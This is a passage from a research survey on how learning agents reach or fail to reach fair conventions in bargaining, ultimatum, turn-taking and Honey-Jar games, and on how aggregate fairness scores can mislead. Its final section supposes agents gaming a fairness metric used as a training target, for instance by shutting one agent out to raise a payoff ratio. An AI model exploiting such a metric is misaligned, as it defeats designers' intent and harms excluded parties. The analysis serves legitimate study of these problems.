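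The outcome also depends on the kind of error agents make. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, assume that agents make a mistake less often when it would reduce their payoff more. They prove that the long-run convention is then the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' payoffs (Nash welfare). This split isn't always equal. For example, if 10 units are divided and one side's payoff is its share while the other's is the square root of its share, the first side gets about 6.67 units and the second about 3.33.

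Hwang and Rey-Bellet also consider agents that experiment only with demands that would benefit them if they became the convention. In this case, the long-run division is more equal than the Nash solution. With unrestricted errors, a group can accidentally move from equal division to a convention that is worse for it, which does not happen when all experiments are self-serving.

These predictions all concern the very long run. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated agents that remember their last several opponents, and measured how long a population takes to leave the passive-aggressive state. With only 10 agents, an error rate of 10% and a memory of 13 encounters, the population took over 100,000 periods on average to reach the equal split. With a memory of 18, it took around a million. The waiting time grows exponentially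 with both memory and population size. In one run with 100 agents, the passive-aggressive state lasted for more than a billion periods, so for practical purposes a population like this stays wherever it first settles.

### Group labels

In a single population, a 7-3 split can't easily become a general convention, because two agents who meet have no way to tell which of them should get 7. A visible label solves this. If each agent is either green or yellow, they can settle on a rule that greens demand 7 from yellows and yellows demand 3 from greens.

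Labels largely remove the efficiency argument for equal division. Without them, the unequal state wastes resources through constant clashes, but the greens and yellows in this example divide all 10 units in every encounter. A yellow agent that demands 5 from a green gets nothing, so it has no reason to deviate alone.

Axtell and colleagues simulated this with 50 dark and 50 light agents. The two types had the same memory and followed the same decision rule, but each agent kept separate records of how dark and light opponents had behaved. In one run, after 150 periods, nearly everyone was splitting equally, both within and between the groups. In another, after 225 periods, dark agents were demanding 7 from light agents and getting it, while each group still split equally among its own members. If half of an agent's encounters are within its group, dark agents average 6 and light agents 4.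 In a third run, the light agents were also stuck in the passive-aggressive state among themselves, so they did badly both with dark agents and with each other.

The equal split is still the long-run prediction when agents have labels, provided errors are rare and the population and memory are large enough. But populations left the class system so rarely that Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure systematically how long this took, even in small populations.

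It is less clear how often classes form. Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues (2011), in *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, replicated the simulation and confirmed with Axtell that they were using the same decision rule. Classes never emerged with 100 agents and a memory of 20, as in the original, but they did in some runs with 20 agents and a memory of 5. A likely reason is that random early experiences average out in large groups with long memories, and the best reply to an even mixture of demands is to demand 5.

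Classes became much more common when Poza and colleagues changed the rule so that agents responded only to the most frequent demand in memory. Suppose an agent remembers nine demands of 7, eight of 5 and eight of 3. Under the original rule, it demands 5, which has an expected payoff of 3.2. Under the new one, it assumes the next opponent will demand 7, so it demands only 3. The new rule makes agents give in more readily, and their opponents learn to exploit this.

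Poza and colleagues also placed agents on a grid, where each agent dealt only with its neighbours. When the two types occupied separate zones with two borders between them, each border could develop its own convention. Dark agents could get 7 at one border and 3 at the other, or the types could split equally at one border and unequally at the other. The type labels have no fixed meaning in the model, and agents at the two borders learn from separate histories.

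In other games, labels make everyone better off, but some gain more than others. O'Connor's example is a division of labour in which two people succeed only if they do different jobs, and one job is better than the other. If everyone in one group does the better job, the groups coordinate perfectly, whereas unlabelled agents often choose the same job. Bach or Stravinsky is similar, since one player has to accept the less attractive role in any single round.

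### Smaller and weaker groups

The two groups in these simulations are the same size, so which one comes out ahead is a matter of chance. The philosophers Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor have studied groups of unequal size. If 10% of agents belong to a minority and everyone meets at random, 90% of a minority agent's encounters are with the majority, but only 10% of a majority agent's encounters are with the minority. Minority agents therefore get nine times as much experience with the other group and adapt to it much faster. In many of their models, this leaves the minority with the smaller share. Bruner named this the cultural Red King effect, after a finding in biology that the slower-evolving of two cooperating species gains more.

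A version with only the demands 3 and 7 shows how adapting faster can be a disadvantage. Demanding 7 is better than demanding 3 only if fewer than 4/7 of the other group, about 57%, also demand 7. Suppose 65% of each group starts out demanding 7. That demand earns an average of 2.45, so agents in both groups start switching to 3. The minority switches nine times as fast, and its fraction demanding 7 falls below 57% while the majority's is still around 64%. Demanding 7 is now better for the majority, so its members start switching back. Because more than 57% of the majority still demand 7, the minority keeps switching until all its members demand 3.

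Learning faster can also be an advantage. If 50% of each group starts out demanding 7, that demand earns 3.5 on average, and more members of both groups adopt it. The minority learns faster and passes 57% first, so the majority has to give in. The faster group gets the smaller share when both groups start by learning to demand less, and the larger share when both start by learning to demand more.

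When 5 is also a possible demand, agents more often learn first to demand 3, because a demand of 7 also fails against anyone who demands 5. Demanding 7 earns more than demanding 3 only if more than 3/7 of the other group demands 3. If all mixtures of the three demands are equally likely at the start, this is true about a third of the time. With more extreme demands of 1 and 9 in place of 3 and 7, the high demand would earn more than the low one in most starting mixtures, so adapting quickly would be less of a disadvantage and might well help.

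Bruner and O'Connor have also modelled differences in power by giving one group a better payoff when bargaining fails. Suppose that in the game with demands of 3 and 7, the stronger group gets 2 from a disagreement and the weaker group gets 0. If 65% of each group demands 7, that demand earns 3.75 on average for the stronger group and 2.45 for the weaker one. The stronger group therefore learns to demand more and the weaker group to demand less, even if both learn at the same speed. An outside option had a similar effect on the Nash and egalitarian welfare functions, but here the agents reach the unequal split by trial and error.

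### Learning from one's own reward

An agent that copies others needs to see how well they are doing, and one that makes a best reply needs to know the rules of the game and what its opponents demanded. An independent learner may know only what it demanded and what it received.

*Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch, 2018) rebuilds the class model with agents of this kind. Each agent keeps a score for each of three possible demands. After an encounter, it reduces all three scores by 5% and adds the fraction of the resource it received to the score of the demand it just made. It tends to pick demands with higher scores. This update rule is close to single-state Q-learning, except that Q-learning changes only the value of the action taken.

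The results depend on how strongly agents favour demands with higher scores. If this preference is very weak, agents never develop clear preferences among the demands. If it is intermediate, everyone ends up demanding 5. If it is strong, the population may settle on 5, on a mixture of 3 and 7, or on everyone demanding 3, depending on the starting scores.

The last of these is not an equilibrium of the game, since an agent could get 7 by asking for it. The agents stay there because they have almost stopped exploring. In Weisbuch's main simulations, the score for 3 settles at 6 while the others decay towards 0. An agent then tries something else only about once in 80,000 encounters. Even if it tries 7 and succeeds, the score for 7 rises only to 0.7. An agent that made best replies to its memories would switch to 7 immediately.

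Weisbuch found that when agents had group labels, unequal conventions never emerged from unbiased starting scores. But if one group started out leaning towards demanding 7, learning could strengthen that leaning until the other group always demanded 3. This convention then lasted indefinitely. He concludes that learning reinforces existing discrimination but does not create it.

The finding that an early advantage persists probably carries over to AI agents trained on their own rewards, but the finding that unbiased learners avoid inequality is less likely to. Weisbuch's groups had 100 members each, so one agent's lucky streak made little difference. Two AI agents that always face each other are more like two groups of one, and a few early successes could give one of them a lasting lead. This doesn't require visible labels, since each agent has only one partner to learn about.

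An agent trained only against copies of itself is closer to the single-population case, because it faces the same demands it makes. High demands then clash with each other, which favours a demand of 5. This pressure weakens if the agent can condition on anything that distinguishes the two sides, such as who moves first or an identification number, because these can work the same way colours do.

The effects of speed should also carry over, because separately designed agents can differ in their learning rates (η) or in how much experience they have with each other. As with minorities, whether the faster learner gains or loses would depend on what it learns first.

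Unlike randomly matched agents, a fixed pair can also take turns getting 7 and 3, so that each averages 5, or one agent can punish the other for greedy demands, as in the arrangements covered by the folk theorem. Both require the agents to remember earlier rounds.

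## Q-learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game

Two learners that remember earlier rounds could learn to punish greed. Equilibrium theory doesn't determine whether they will, but simulations with Q-learning agents give a partial answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents' main problem is to avoid mutual defection. The ultimatum game tests fairness more directly because the agents have to divide a fixed sum.

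### Learning to cooperate

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) paired Q-learners with each other and with tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's previous move. All the Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. With the payoffs from the earlier example (5, 3, 1 and 0), the best reply for a patient player (γ above 2/3) is to cooperate every time, because defecting once and then returning to cooperation earns 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3.

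The learners had more trouble when they played each other, because each had to adapt to a partner that was also changing. Agents did best when they could see more past rounds, stored their estimates in a table rather than a neural network, and explored for longer.

Kimbrough and Lu (2005), in *Simple reinforcement learning agents*, claim that Q-learners tend to maximise the total payoff, even when the result is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. Their agents remembered only the previous round and played each game for 200,000 rounds in each of 100 runs, with η = 0.2 and γ = 0.95. The claim holds up well in a mild prisoner's dilemma, where both agents cooperated in about 94% of the final rounds. In this game, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 0.05 each, and a lone defector gets 3.05.

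Cooperation is much less common with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When the agents explored in 1% of rounds, both cooperated 35% of the time and both defected 55% of the time. Each earned about 1.85 per round, compared with 3 for full cooperation. When they followed a different rule and explored more at the start, mutual cooperation fell to 8% and mutual defection rose to 75%.

Kimbrough and Lu also tested Bach or Stravinsky, with payoffs of 2 and 1. The agents took turns in only 11 of 100 runs. In most of the others they settled on one concert, so one player kept getting its favourite. Averaged over all runs, the agents spent about half their time at each concert, so the two players seem to have done equally well overall. An average over many runs can therefore look fair even if most individual runs are not.

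*Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) varies the learning rate and discount factor of Q-learning agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 1.2 and a lone cooperator loses 0.2. Each agent chooses based on what both did in the last round. Agents with a low learning rate mostly cooperated when the discount factor was high, and cooperated some of the time when it was low. Agents with a high learning rate and a low discount factor always defected.

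The successful agents followed a rule called "win-stay, lose-shift", under which a player repeats its last action after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. Suppose both are cooperating and one defects by accident. The defector gets 1.2 and defects again, while the other loses 0.2 and switches to defection. Both then get 0, so both switch back to cooperation. Because the pair recovers from accidents, the rule is well suited to agents that explore. If each agent picks at random in 1% of rounds, an accidental defection happens about once every 100 rounds, and a pair that punished defection forever would soon stop cooperating for good.

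Under this rule, a deliberate defection earns 1.2 and then 0 instead of 1 and 1, so it is worthwhile only if γ is below 0.2. But with the standard payoffs, it earns 5 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3, which is better for any γ below 1. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore can't sustain cooperation in the standard game. This may partly explain why Kimbrough and Lu's agents defected so often in it, even though they were patient.

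Ding and colleagues also measured fairness, as the gap between the agents' payoffs over two consecutive rounds. The gap was close to zero under most settings, including those where both agents always defected and got nothing. It was largest near the border between high cooperation and full defection. In one of the repeating patterns they identified, one agent always cooperates while the other defects every second round, as in the unequal equilibrium described earlier. With these payoffs, the first agent averages 0.4 per round and the second 1.1.

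### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a selfish proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), proposers in ultimatum game experiments across many cultures typically offer 40% to 50% of the total, and about half of responders reject offers below 20%. Explanations of this behaviour often involve concern for fairness, reputation or empathy. The same team had earlier argued that none of these is necessary, because agents that only maximise their own long-term reward can learn to split equally.

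*Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of the ultimatum game in which two Q-learners divide a sum of 1. The proposer can offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder chooses one of the same three numbers as the lowest offer it will accept. The players swap roles every round. Each player has one Q-table for proposing and another for responding, and each table has a row for each of the nine possible combinations of offer and minimum from the last round. The players explore in 1% of rounds. Neither player's reward includes a fairness term, although other researchers have added one in this game.

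The responder sets its minimum without seeing the offer, which makes an equal split easier to sustain than in the usual version. As in the Nash demand game, any minimum equal to the offer gives an equilibrium even in a single round, whether at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. The selfish prediction is the equilibrium at 0.3, and the simulation tests which of the three the learners reach.

Zheng and colleagues ran the game 100 times for each combination of η and γ. When η was low and γ was high, nearly all offers and acceptance thresholds were 0.5. Otherwise, the low offer usually prevailed. Generous offers of 0.8 were rare except among agents that were both forgetful (high η) and short-sighted (low γ). These responders accepted any offer, and these proposers chose their offers almost at random.

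The size of the low offer also mattered. The table gives results for η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Its last column shows when a responder would gain by giving up one deal to get equal splits afterwards.

| Low offer | Equal splits in the simulations | Smallest γ at which losing one deal pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Nearly all | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | About 80% | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | About half | 0.9 |

The last column comes from a short calculation. A responder that accepts a low offer l in every round expects a total of l/(1 − γ). If it instead demands 0.5, and so loses one deal but gets 0.5 in every later round, it expects 0.5γ/(1 − γ). The second total is larger if γ is above 2l. For an offer of 0.45, the two totals are equal at γ = 0.9, which fits the roughly even result in the simulations. For an offer of 0.3, they are equal at γ = 0.6, which fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that learners with γ = 0.6 and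 η = 0.12 reached the low and equal splits about equally often.

### How the learners reach an equal split

In the first phase, the learners abandon choices that earn little. At the start all choices are about equally common, so a minimum of 0.8 leads to a deal only a third of the time, and responders drop it first. Offers of 0.8 always succeed but leave the proposer with only 0.2, so proposers soon stop making them. An offer of 0.3 to a responder who wants 0.5 earns nothing for either player, so that combination disappears too. After about 60,000 rounds, nearly every round ends in a deal, and three combinations remain:

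- an offer of 0.5 and a minimum of 0.5
- an offer of 0.3 and a minimum of 0.3
- an offer of 0.5 and a minimum of 0.3

The last combination doesn't last through the second phase. A proposer facing a minimum of 0.3 eventually tries offering 0.3 and earns 0.7 instead of 0.5. The responder could have prevented this by raising its minimum to 0.5, but while the proposer offers 0.5, the responder gets 0.5 with either minimum, so its rewards don't favor the higher one.

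Once offers have fallen to 0.3, a patient responder has a reason to try a minimum of 0.5. An offer of 0.3 is then rejected, and both players get nothing. If the proposer responds by raising its offer to 0.5, both players earn 0.5 in every round, which reinforces these choices. If it doesn't, the responder keeps getting nothing until it goes back to accepting 0.3, and the rewards then reinforce that split. Exploration can move a pair from one split to the other early on, but it rarely does later.

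An equal split can also break down early on. While the proposer offers 0.5, a responder that happens to lower its minimum acceptable offer loses nothing immediately. The proposer may then learn that the responder accepts a lower offer, and the pair can get stuck at 0.3.

If the discount factor γ is low, the equal splits that a responder might get later don't make up for the deal it loses by rejecting an offer now. If the learning rate η is high, the learners overwrite old estimates too quickly to develop stable responses. At η = 0.9, a single round replaces 90% of the old estimate, so one unusual result can reverse a preference that took many rounds to form.

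### Does the menu build in the result?

The proposer has only three possible offers, with 0.5 in the middle, so the players can't settle on 0.4 or 0.45. If the responder rejects 0.3, the proposer's smallest possible concession is an equal split. The demand games in the previous section have the same limitation because they allow only demands of 3, 5 and 7. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous range of offers would be more realistic.

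The menu also gives 0.5 an early advantage. If the responder chooses its minimum at random, an offer of 0.3 succeeds a third of the time and earns the proposer 0.23 on average. An offer of 0.5 succeeds two-thirds of the time and earns 0.33, while an offer of 0.8 always succeeds but earns only 0.2. An offer of 0.5 would keep this advantage if the minimum were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, because an offer p would then succeed with probability p and earn p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at 0.5.

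A finer menu would probably matter more later, when the learners are bargaining over small differences. By the calculation above, a responder offered 0.49 gains from losing one deal to get 0.5 only if γ is above 0.98. With γ at 0.9, it would have no reason to reject anything above 0.45, so offers could settle a little below half. The responder's patience also doesn't explain why demands stop at 0.5, since at the same γ, losing one deal to move from 0.5 to 0.6 would be worthwhile if the proposer gave in. In the simulation, high demands disappear because they fail so often at the start.

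Two other results suggest that the menu of options doesn't fully explain the fair outcomes. When Zheng and colleagues changed the options to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, equal splits still dominated for patient learners with a low learning rate, though over a smaller range of settings. High minimums remained very rare, even though the highest was now 0.6 instead of 0.8. The 2026 review also describes a study of agents on a grid that learned whether to raise, lower or keep their current offers and minimums, instead of choosing from a fixed list. Valuing past experience and future rewards generally led to more fairness there too. Neither result shows that learners with many possible offers would settle at exactly half.

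### Fixed roles and learning time

In the main simulation, the players alternate roles, so low offers don't necessarily make their long-run payoffs unequal. If both players always offer 0.3 and accept 0.3, each gets 0.7 in one round and 0.3 in the next. Each averages 0.5, the same as if they split every sum equally. Long-run payoffs become unequal only if the players treat each other differently. For instance, if one offers 0.3 and the other offers 0.5, the first averages 0.6 and the second 0.4.

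A player that added up its rewards from both roles would therefore gain little from switching to equal splits. The learners behave differently because they have a separate table for each role, so in effect they don't offset gains in one role against losses in the other. When Zheng and colleagues analyse the proposer's choice, they set the low split's long-run value at 0.7/(1 − γ), as if the player would propose in every round.

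Fixed roles are a better test of whether the players end up equally well off, because a responder that accepts 0.3 then gets 0.3 in every round. Zheng and colleagues report very similar results for fixed roles, and also for roles assigned at random. Equal splits were still common, but some low offers remained. If the low offer is 0.25 and about a fifth of pairs settle on it, the responders in those pairs permanently earn a third as much as their proposers.

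Equal splits also became common in a ring of 50 players, where each player dealt only with its two neighbours. Players eventually chose 0.5 more than 80% of the time. But each player kept separate Q-tables for each neighbour, so the setup is closer to many two-player games than to a group that has to agree on a common rule.

The agents learn extremely slowly. The first phase alone takes about 60,000 rounds, or almost 17 hours at one round per second. The players kept moving between low and equal splits after that, and the mix of outcomes had settled by about 23 million rounds, or nearly nine months at the same speed. Zheng and colleagues took their main measurements after 100 million rounds. Software agents that interact very quickly could play this many rounds, but agents that negotiate a few contracts a week could not.

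The simulations by Zheng and colleagues support the claim that self-interested learners can reach equal splits if they are patient, learn slowly and keep meeting the same partner. This is narrower than the researchers' own conclusion that self-interest is enough to explain the emergence of fairness. The simulations don't explain why someone would reject a low offer from a stranger they will never meet again, since there are no later offers to improve. People also don't learn the game over millions of rounds during an experiment, though they might bring habits from repeated dealings elsewhere. In the 2026 review, the same five researchers concede that other learning models may reproduce human behaviour equally well and that the reinforcement-learning explanation still lacks direct experimental tests.

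### When patience favours the proposer

Patience had the opposite effect in a study of evolving strategies, *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026). The study models separate populations of proposers and responders, so nobody changes roles. The proposer can offer a low amount or half, and the responder can demand either. Each player follows one of four simple rules. "Fair" players always choose half and "unfair" players always choose the low amount, whatever their partner did last. "Compliers" and "anti-compliers" both begin with half, after which compliers copy their partner's last choice and anti-compliers do the opposite.

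Two compliers split equally in every round. If the low amount is 0.05, an unfair proposer who meets a complying responder gets nothing in the first round, because the responder begins by demanding half. The responder then copies the low offer and accepts 0.05 in every later round, leaving the proposer with 0.95. With discount factor γ, the unfair proposer's average discounted payoff is 0.95γ, compared with 0.5 for a proposer who complies. Being unfair therefore gives the proposer a higher payoff if γ is above 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53.

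Below this value, a population of compliers in both roles can resist a few newcomers who always choose the low amount. Above it, the population can resist them only if the responders always demand half, so that an unfair proposer never gets a deal. Mandal and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment with people, in which responders rejected many fair offers to build a reputation for toughness.

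Even tough responders don't protect equal splits completely. Against complying proposers, a responder who complies gets 0.5 in every round, the same as one who always demands half, so complying responders can spread by chance. Unfair proposers can then exploit them if γ is high. Zheng and colleagues' learners had a similar weakness, since a responder could lower its minimum without an immediate loss of payoff.

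Mandal and colleagues also simulated long-run evolution with occasional new strategies, starting from populations that always chose the low amount. When payoffs strongly affected which strategies spread, equal splits became less common as γ increased. In large populations, equal splits dropped suddenly at about γ = 0.53. With 50 players in each role, complying pairs were common at γ = 0.3 but almost absent at γ = 0.9, where unfair pairs were more frequent.

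The two studies reach opposite conclusions about patience partly because a different player benefits from holding out in each. Zheng and colleagues' responder can give up one deal to get better offers later, while Mandal and colleagues' unfair proposer gives up one deal to keep making low offers. Complying responders are easy to exploit because they copy the proposer after the first round, whereas a Q-learner can keep testing higher demands, at least until its policy has settled.

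If both players can hold out, the responder has a slight advantage. Suppose they are choosing between offers of 0.3 and 0.5, and γ is 0.9. The responder could lose up to four deals and still come out ahead if it then got 0.5 in every round. The proposer could lose only three and still come out ahead if it then kept 0.7 in every round. The responder can hold out longer because it would lose 40% of its payoff by giving in (0.3 instead of 0.5), while the proposer would lose only 29% (0.5 instead of 0.7). Comparing proportional losses in this way favours the equal split here because it has the higher product of payoffs, which is also the criterion in the Nash bargaining solution.

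Q-learners don't calculate how long they can hold out, so this is only a rough guide to what they learn, but it suggests that equal patience matters. If the responder's γ were 0.5, raising its share from 0.3 to 0.5 would not be worth losing even one deal, and a more patient proposer could probably keep offering 0.3. Zheng and colleagues gave both players the same learning rate and discount factor, so their simulations don't test what happens when separately designed agents differ in patience.

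## Learning to take turns, and fairness scores that mislead

Two agents dividing a sum of money can reach a fair outcome in a single round. But many prizes, such as the right to cross a single-lane bridge first or to transmit on a radio channel, can go to only one agent at a time. Agents competing for these prizes can be equal only over many rounds, usually by taking turns. Most fairness scores add up what each agent has won and ignore the order of the wins, so they can be high even when the agents aren't taking turns.

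### The Battle of the Exes

Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, studied how people handle this problem in a game called the Battle of the Exes. Two former partners take their coffee break at the same time in a town with two coffee shops, one better than the other. If they go to different shops, the one at the better shop gets the larger payoff and the other gets the smaller. If they meet, both get nothing. When they choose simultaneously, this is Bach or Stravinsky with the actions relabelled, because each player either insists on its favourite or gives way, and both get a payoff only if exactly one gives way.

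The efficient equilibria of a single round are therefore unfair here too. In the mixed equilibrium, with prizes of 4 cents and 1 cent, each player goes to the better shop 80% of the time. The players meet in 68% of rounds and average 0.8 cents each per round, less than the 1 cent a player would get by always going to the worse shop while the other always goes to the better one.

When the game is repeated, the players can again be fair and efficient by taking turns or following a public signal. For example, if the shops were carts that swapped places at random each morning, each player could always go to the same corner and get the better coffee about half the time.

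Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 568 people online and paired them for 50 or 60 rounds. Each player sent a marker towards one of two targets on a screen. In the single-choice version, players picked a target in secret and couldn't change course. In the real-time version, they could watch each other move and turn around at any point.

| Version | Prizes | Efficiency | Fairness | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
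| Single choice | 2¢ and 1¢ | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Single choice | 4¢ and 1¢ | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Real time | 2¢ and 1¢ | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Real time | 4¢ and 1¢ | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Efficiency is the share of the available money that a pair earned. Fairness is the number of better prizes won by the player who won fewer, divided by the number the other player won. The last column measures how hard it is to predict a round from the one before.

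People who could see each other move collided less often. Their play settled into the most regular patterns of any condition when the prizes were 4 cents and 1 cent, and was the least regular when they were 2 cents and 1 cent. Hawkins and Goldstone suggest that players can work out each round as it comes when little is at stake, but higher stakes push them to establish a convention. Consistent with this, the high-stakes pairs fought longer over the better prize in early rounds but gave way more quickly in later ones.

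The real-time version with high stakes therefore favoured stable conventions most, but these averages don't show how many pairs took turns. An average fairness of 0.69 could mean that most pairs split the better prizes about 3 to 2, or that some pairs shared them equally while in others one player dominated. Pairs that follow a public signal also get a high fairness score without alternating, and following a signal was more common in the single-choice version.

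Selfish learners can also learn to alternate in this game, but much more slowly. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2019), in *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners*, gave two Q-learners a memory of the last outcome. In the single-choice version, the learners could always reach turn-taking if γ was above 0.995, η was below 0.5 and they played more than 100,000 rounds, whereas people needed about 25. The real-time version helped people but made things worse for the learners, which put off the decision by endlessly switching targets. At a γ of 0.99, turn-taking disappeared.

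Other learning rules do better. *How individuals learn to take turns* (Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, 2005) simulates two drivers who repeatedly choose between two routes. The simulated drivers used a generalised form of win-stay, lose-shift and learned to alternate comparably to people in an experiment. *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions* (Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues, 2020) adds reinforcement learning to agents with built-in reflexes for approaching rewards and avoiding collisions. These agents matched people's efficiency and fairness in the Battle of the Exes.

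### The Honey-Jar Game

With more than two agents, taking turns requires rotating through the whole group. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Coordination Gap* with groups of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 Q-learners playing the Honey-Jar Game. The agents start two steps from a jar of honey and can see each other's positions. At each time step, every agent either moves forward or stays where it is. The round ends as soon as any agent reaches the jar.

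An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several agents arrive together, but not all of them, each gets 100/n, where n is the total number of agents. Agents that haven't arrived get nothing. If all arrive together, the jar jams and nobody gets anything. With three agents, a lone winner gets 100, while two that tie get 33 each.

In the Honey-Jar Game, an agent that lets another win gets nothing that round, so it benefits only if it gets a turn later. This makes giving way harder to learn than in the Battle of the Exes, where the player who gives way still gets the smaller prize.

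Papadopoulos and colleagues compared the learners with agents that moved or stayed at random. Two random agents produced a lone winner in 82% of rounds, but five did so in only 48% and ten in 19%. The comparison matters because random play gives everyone roughly equal totals, and two random agents scored 0.97 for fairness without learning anything.

### Measuring alternation

The ideal in this study is perfect alternation, in which every agent wins alone exactly once in any n consecutive rounds. Suppose two agents, A and B, play six rounds. ABABAB is perfect alternation, while in AAABBB, B waits until A has won three times. Both sequences give each agent three wins, so they have the same Gini index, ratio of lowest to highest payoff, and undiscounted welfare scores.

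Papadopoulos and colleagues define six alternation measures that depend on the order of the wins. Each looks at every run of n consecutive rounds, called a window, gives it a score between 0 and 1, and averages the scores. Their main measure scores a window as

(f/τ)² × Σ(n − Y) / (n(n − 1)).

Here f is the number of different agents that reach the jar during the window, and τ is the total number of arrivals. Y is the number of arrivals in one round, and the sum runs over the n rounds of the window. The first factor is low if the same agents keep arriving, and the second is low if many arrive in the same round.

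In ABABAB, every window contains one win by each agent and scores (2/2)² × (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The windows of AAABBB are AA, AA, AB, BB and BB. The mixed window scores 1 and each of the others scores (1/2)² = 0.25, for an average of 0.4. Random play scores higher, at 0.49, because two random agents often take turns by chance. If each agent won fifty times in a row, the average would fall to 0.26, almost the same as the 0.25 when one agent wins every round.

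### What the Q-learners did

One version of the learners saw only the agents' positions. The other also remembered which agent, if any, had won alone in the previous round. The table shows the main alternation measure for both, using figures from *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team.

| Agents | Random play | Without memory | Shortfall | With memory | Shortfall |
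|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.486 | 0.315 | 35% | 0.322 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.359 | 0.134 | 63% | 0.142 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.243 | 0.059 | 76% | 0.062 | 74% |
| 8 | 0.147 | 0.025 | 83% | 0.047 | 68% |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.016 | 86% | 0.048 | 57% |

Learned play was worse than random play at every group size. If x of the n agents rotate perfectly and the rest never reach the jar, every window scores (x/n)². Ten learners with memory scored about the same as a group in which two agents take turns and the other eight get nothing.

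The other measures mostly show the same pattern. One of them multiplies the share of rounds with a lone winner by the share of agents that ever reach the jar. On this measure, ten learners scored 92% below random play without memory but only 10% below it with memory. The only exception was the squared version of this measure, on which ten agents with memory did 5% to 7% better than random play.

The conventional score, reward fairness, gave the opposite impression. It compares the agents' total payoffs, and it usually exceeded 0.9 in groups of three or more, though it was 0.64 in one version with three agents. For learners without memory in groups of five, eight and ten, it was between 0.96 and 0.99, higher than for random play. With two agents it was only 0.49, which did indicate a problem.

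Comparing efficiency with the random baseline also shows that something was wrong, although not whether the agents were taking turns. Three learners without memory collected 52% of the available reward, compared with 87% for random agents, and the other groups were also less efficient than random agents.

The low efficiency suggests that collisions were a large part of the failure. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that many agents stopped winning alone partway through training and never started again. Agents that keep tying can have very similar totals, because each gets the same small reward every time. Reward fairness was therefore high partly because the agents collided about equally often.

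Alternation scores rose early in training, while the agents were still exploring a lot, then fell below the random baseline as exploration declined. Changing the reward for ties made little difference in groups of three or more.

### Memory, training time and stronger learners

The results for agents without memory are weak evidence about learning, because these agents have almost no way to track whose turn it is. Every round starts from the same positions, so fixed, deterministic policies produce the same outcome every round. Such policies score highest on the main measure when one agent wins alone every time. With n agents, that score is 1/n², or 0.25 for two agents, 0.11 for three and 0.01 for ten, all below random play. The learners' scores were not far above these limits. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that a rotation was possible with either version of the agents' memory, but without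 a record of past rounds, the agents' policies would have to keep changing from round to round.

The failure of the agents that remembered the last winner is more informative, because this objection doesn't apply to them. Knowing the last winner is enough for a rotation of any size, since agent 2 can go after agent 1, agent 3 after agent 2, and so on.

The agents may have had too little training. The two-agent groups played only 1,000 rounds, while Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's learners needed over 100,000 in a game where an agent loses less by giving way. The ten-agent groups played 385,281 rounds, but they had many more situations to learn about. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a single learning rate (0.3), discount factor (0.999) and exploration schedule, and the follow-up's main results are averages over only two random seeds. They describe the outcome as a documented failure rather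 than a general limit of Q-learning.

Each race to the jar is a separate episode, which could be another obstacle to taking turns. Standard Q-learning counts no reward beyond the end of an episode. If the learners follow this convention, giving way gets no credit for a win in the next race, however close γ is to 1.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried a stronger learner, a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network instead of a table. In a group of three, it scored 0.126 on the main measure, slightly below the 0.134 of ordinary Q-learning. These agents had no memory of past rounds either, so a better learning algorithm could hardly have helped. The follow-up leaves open whether neural networks, joint training or explicit fairness objectives would do better.

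### Fairness scores as training targets

The Honey-Jar Game shows how Goodhart's law can apply to a fairness score. Equal totals may be reasonable evidence of sharing among agents that rarely collide, but the learners pursued their own rewards and ended up colliding constantly, which keeps totals equal while turn-taking breaks down. Nobody trained them to increase reward fairness. If a designer added it to the objective, the agents would have a direct incentive to exploit its flaws.

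One flaw is that *The Coordination Gap* calculates the ratio of lowest to highest payoff only over agents that earn something. Suppose three agents earn 500, 500 and 100, which gives a ratio of 0.2. If the first two then keep the third from earning anything, the ratio rises to 1. Agents could also get a perfect score by colliding in rotating pairs. Three agents that did this would earn equal totals but collect only 67 per round between them instead of 100.

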